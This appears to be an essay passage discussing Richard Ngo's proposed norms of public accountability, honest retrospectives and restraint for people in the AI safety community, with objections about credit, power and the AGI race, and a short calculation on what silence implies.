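Ngo would value a frank account of the past more than a short delay. He wants people to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and later to admit when those beliefs turn out to be false or explain why they no longer matter. He wants individuals to do this in their own names, because no particular person is accountable for a group statement. If the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* carry on racing, for example, critics will find it hard to say which of them has broken their word.

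He also wants people to write honest retrospectives, to give up money, prestige or power when integrity requires it, and to choose as if many others will copy them. He expects people who follow this last norm to be less willing to join an unethical organisation to limit its harm, or to race "because we're the good guys". He accepts that they will miss some opportunities to do good, but thinks they will become more trustworthy.

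Kulveit replied that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. His group learned this when it kept its ideas about language models to itself. MIRI had warned of a similar problem in 2018, saying that donors would struggle to judge work they couldn't see. A researcher could leave a dated, sealed description of an idea with someone trustworthy and claim credit once the idea was widely known, but that might be years after the researcher needed a salary.

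Kulveit also doubted that most people could keep making such sacrifices for long. Ngo answered that a few leaders who behave very well make it easier for others to improve, and that he was trying to raise the best behaviour more than the average. Another commenter then asked whether Ngo's examples were really such leaders, or people who had first gained influence by making the mistakes he warns against. Kulveit had similarly pointed out that people listen to Kokotajlo and Ngo because they once worked at AI companies. Ngo's answer explains why he chose well-known examples, but it doesn't help someone who wants to be heard without first joining a company.

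Ngo's norms also depend on the community having enough power for its restraint to matter. One reply to him describes a hypothetical agreement by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to stop together when their models passed a certain test. Other companies were close behind by then. On the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, a Meta model was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 had caught up with OpenAI's o3. The agreement would have had to include these rivals or let its members keep pace with them. According to the same reply, safety-minded staff had lost most of the political battles inside OpenAI, so demanding more from its leaders might only have shown how weak the staff were.

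Starting a race is also easier than stopping one. Yudkowsky needed nobody's agreement to introduce DeepMind's founders to an investor, but a pause needs the agreement of nearly everyone who could continue. So the community could have had a large effect on the race without having the power to end it. This is a good objection to expecting much from restraint after about 2024, but a weaker one for 2017, when Page Hedley proposed a coalition and far fewer companies were trying to build AGI. The objection doesn't apply to asking people to explain themselves, which they can do however little power they have.

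### Who has written a retrospective

Few people in the AI safety community have publicly examined whether their own work did harm. Ngo gives Christiano some credit for his essay on RLHF, though he finds it defensive, and says the closest Irving has come is his explanation of why he joined the AI Security Institute. Habryka's messages about the Lightcone offices partly count, since he wrote about harm he might have done himself. Ngo has admitted several mistakes and promised to discuss more.

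Ngo says that influential people including Yudkowsky, Shulman, Karnofsky and Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, have written nothing of the kind. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky have touched on the subject in interviews, but neither fully explained what he had expected, what had happened and what he would now do differently.

Their silence is weak evidence of motive. People may stay silent because they think they have nothing to regret, are bound by a confidentiality agreement, or expect critics to quote any admission out of context. Suppose that 90% of people who had fooled themselves would never write a retrospective, and that 80% of those who had reasoned well wouldn't either. If we first thought a person was equally likely to be in either group, their silence should raise our estimate that they had fooled themselves only from 50% to 53%.

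Someone's silence would tell us more if they had been asked a specific question in public and were free to answer it. Ngo's sequence may create such cases, because he names the people he wants to hear from and says what he wants them to explain.
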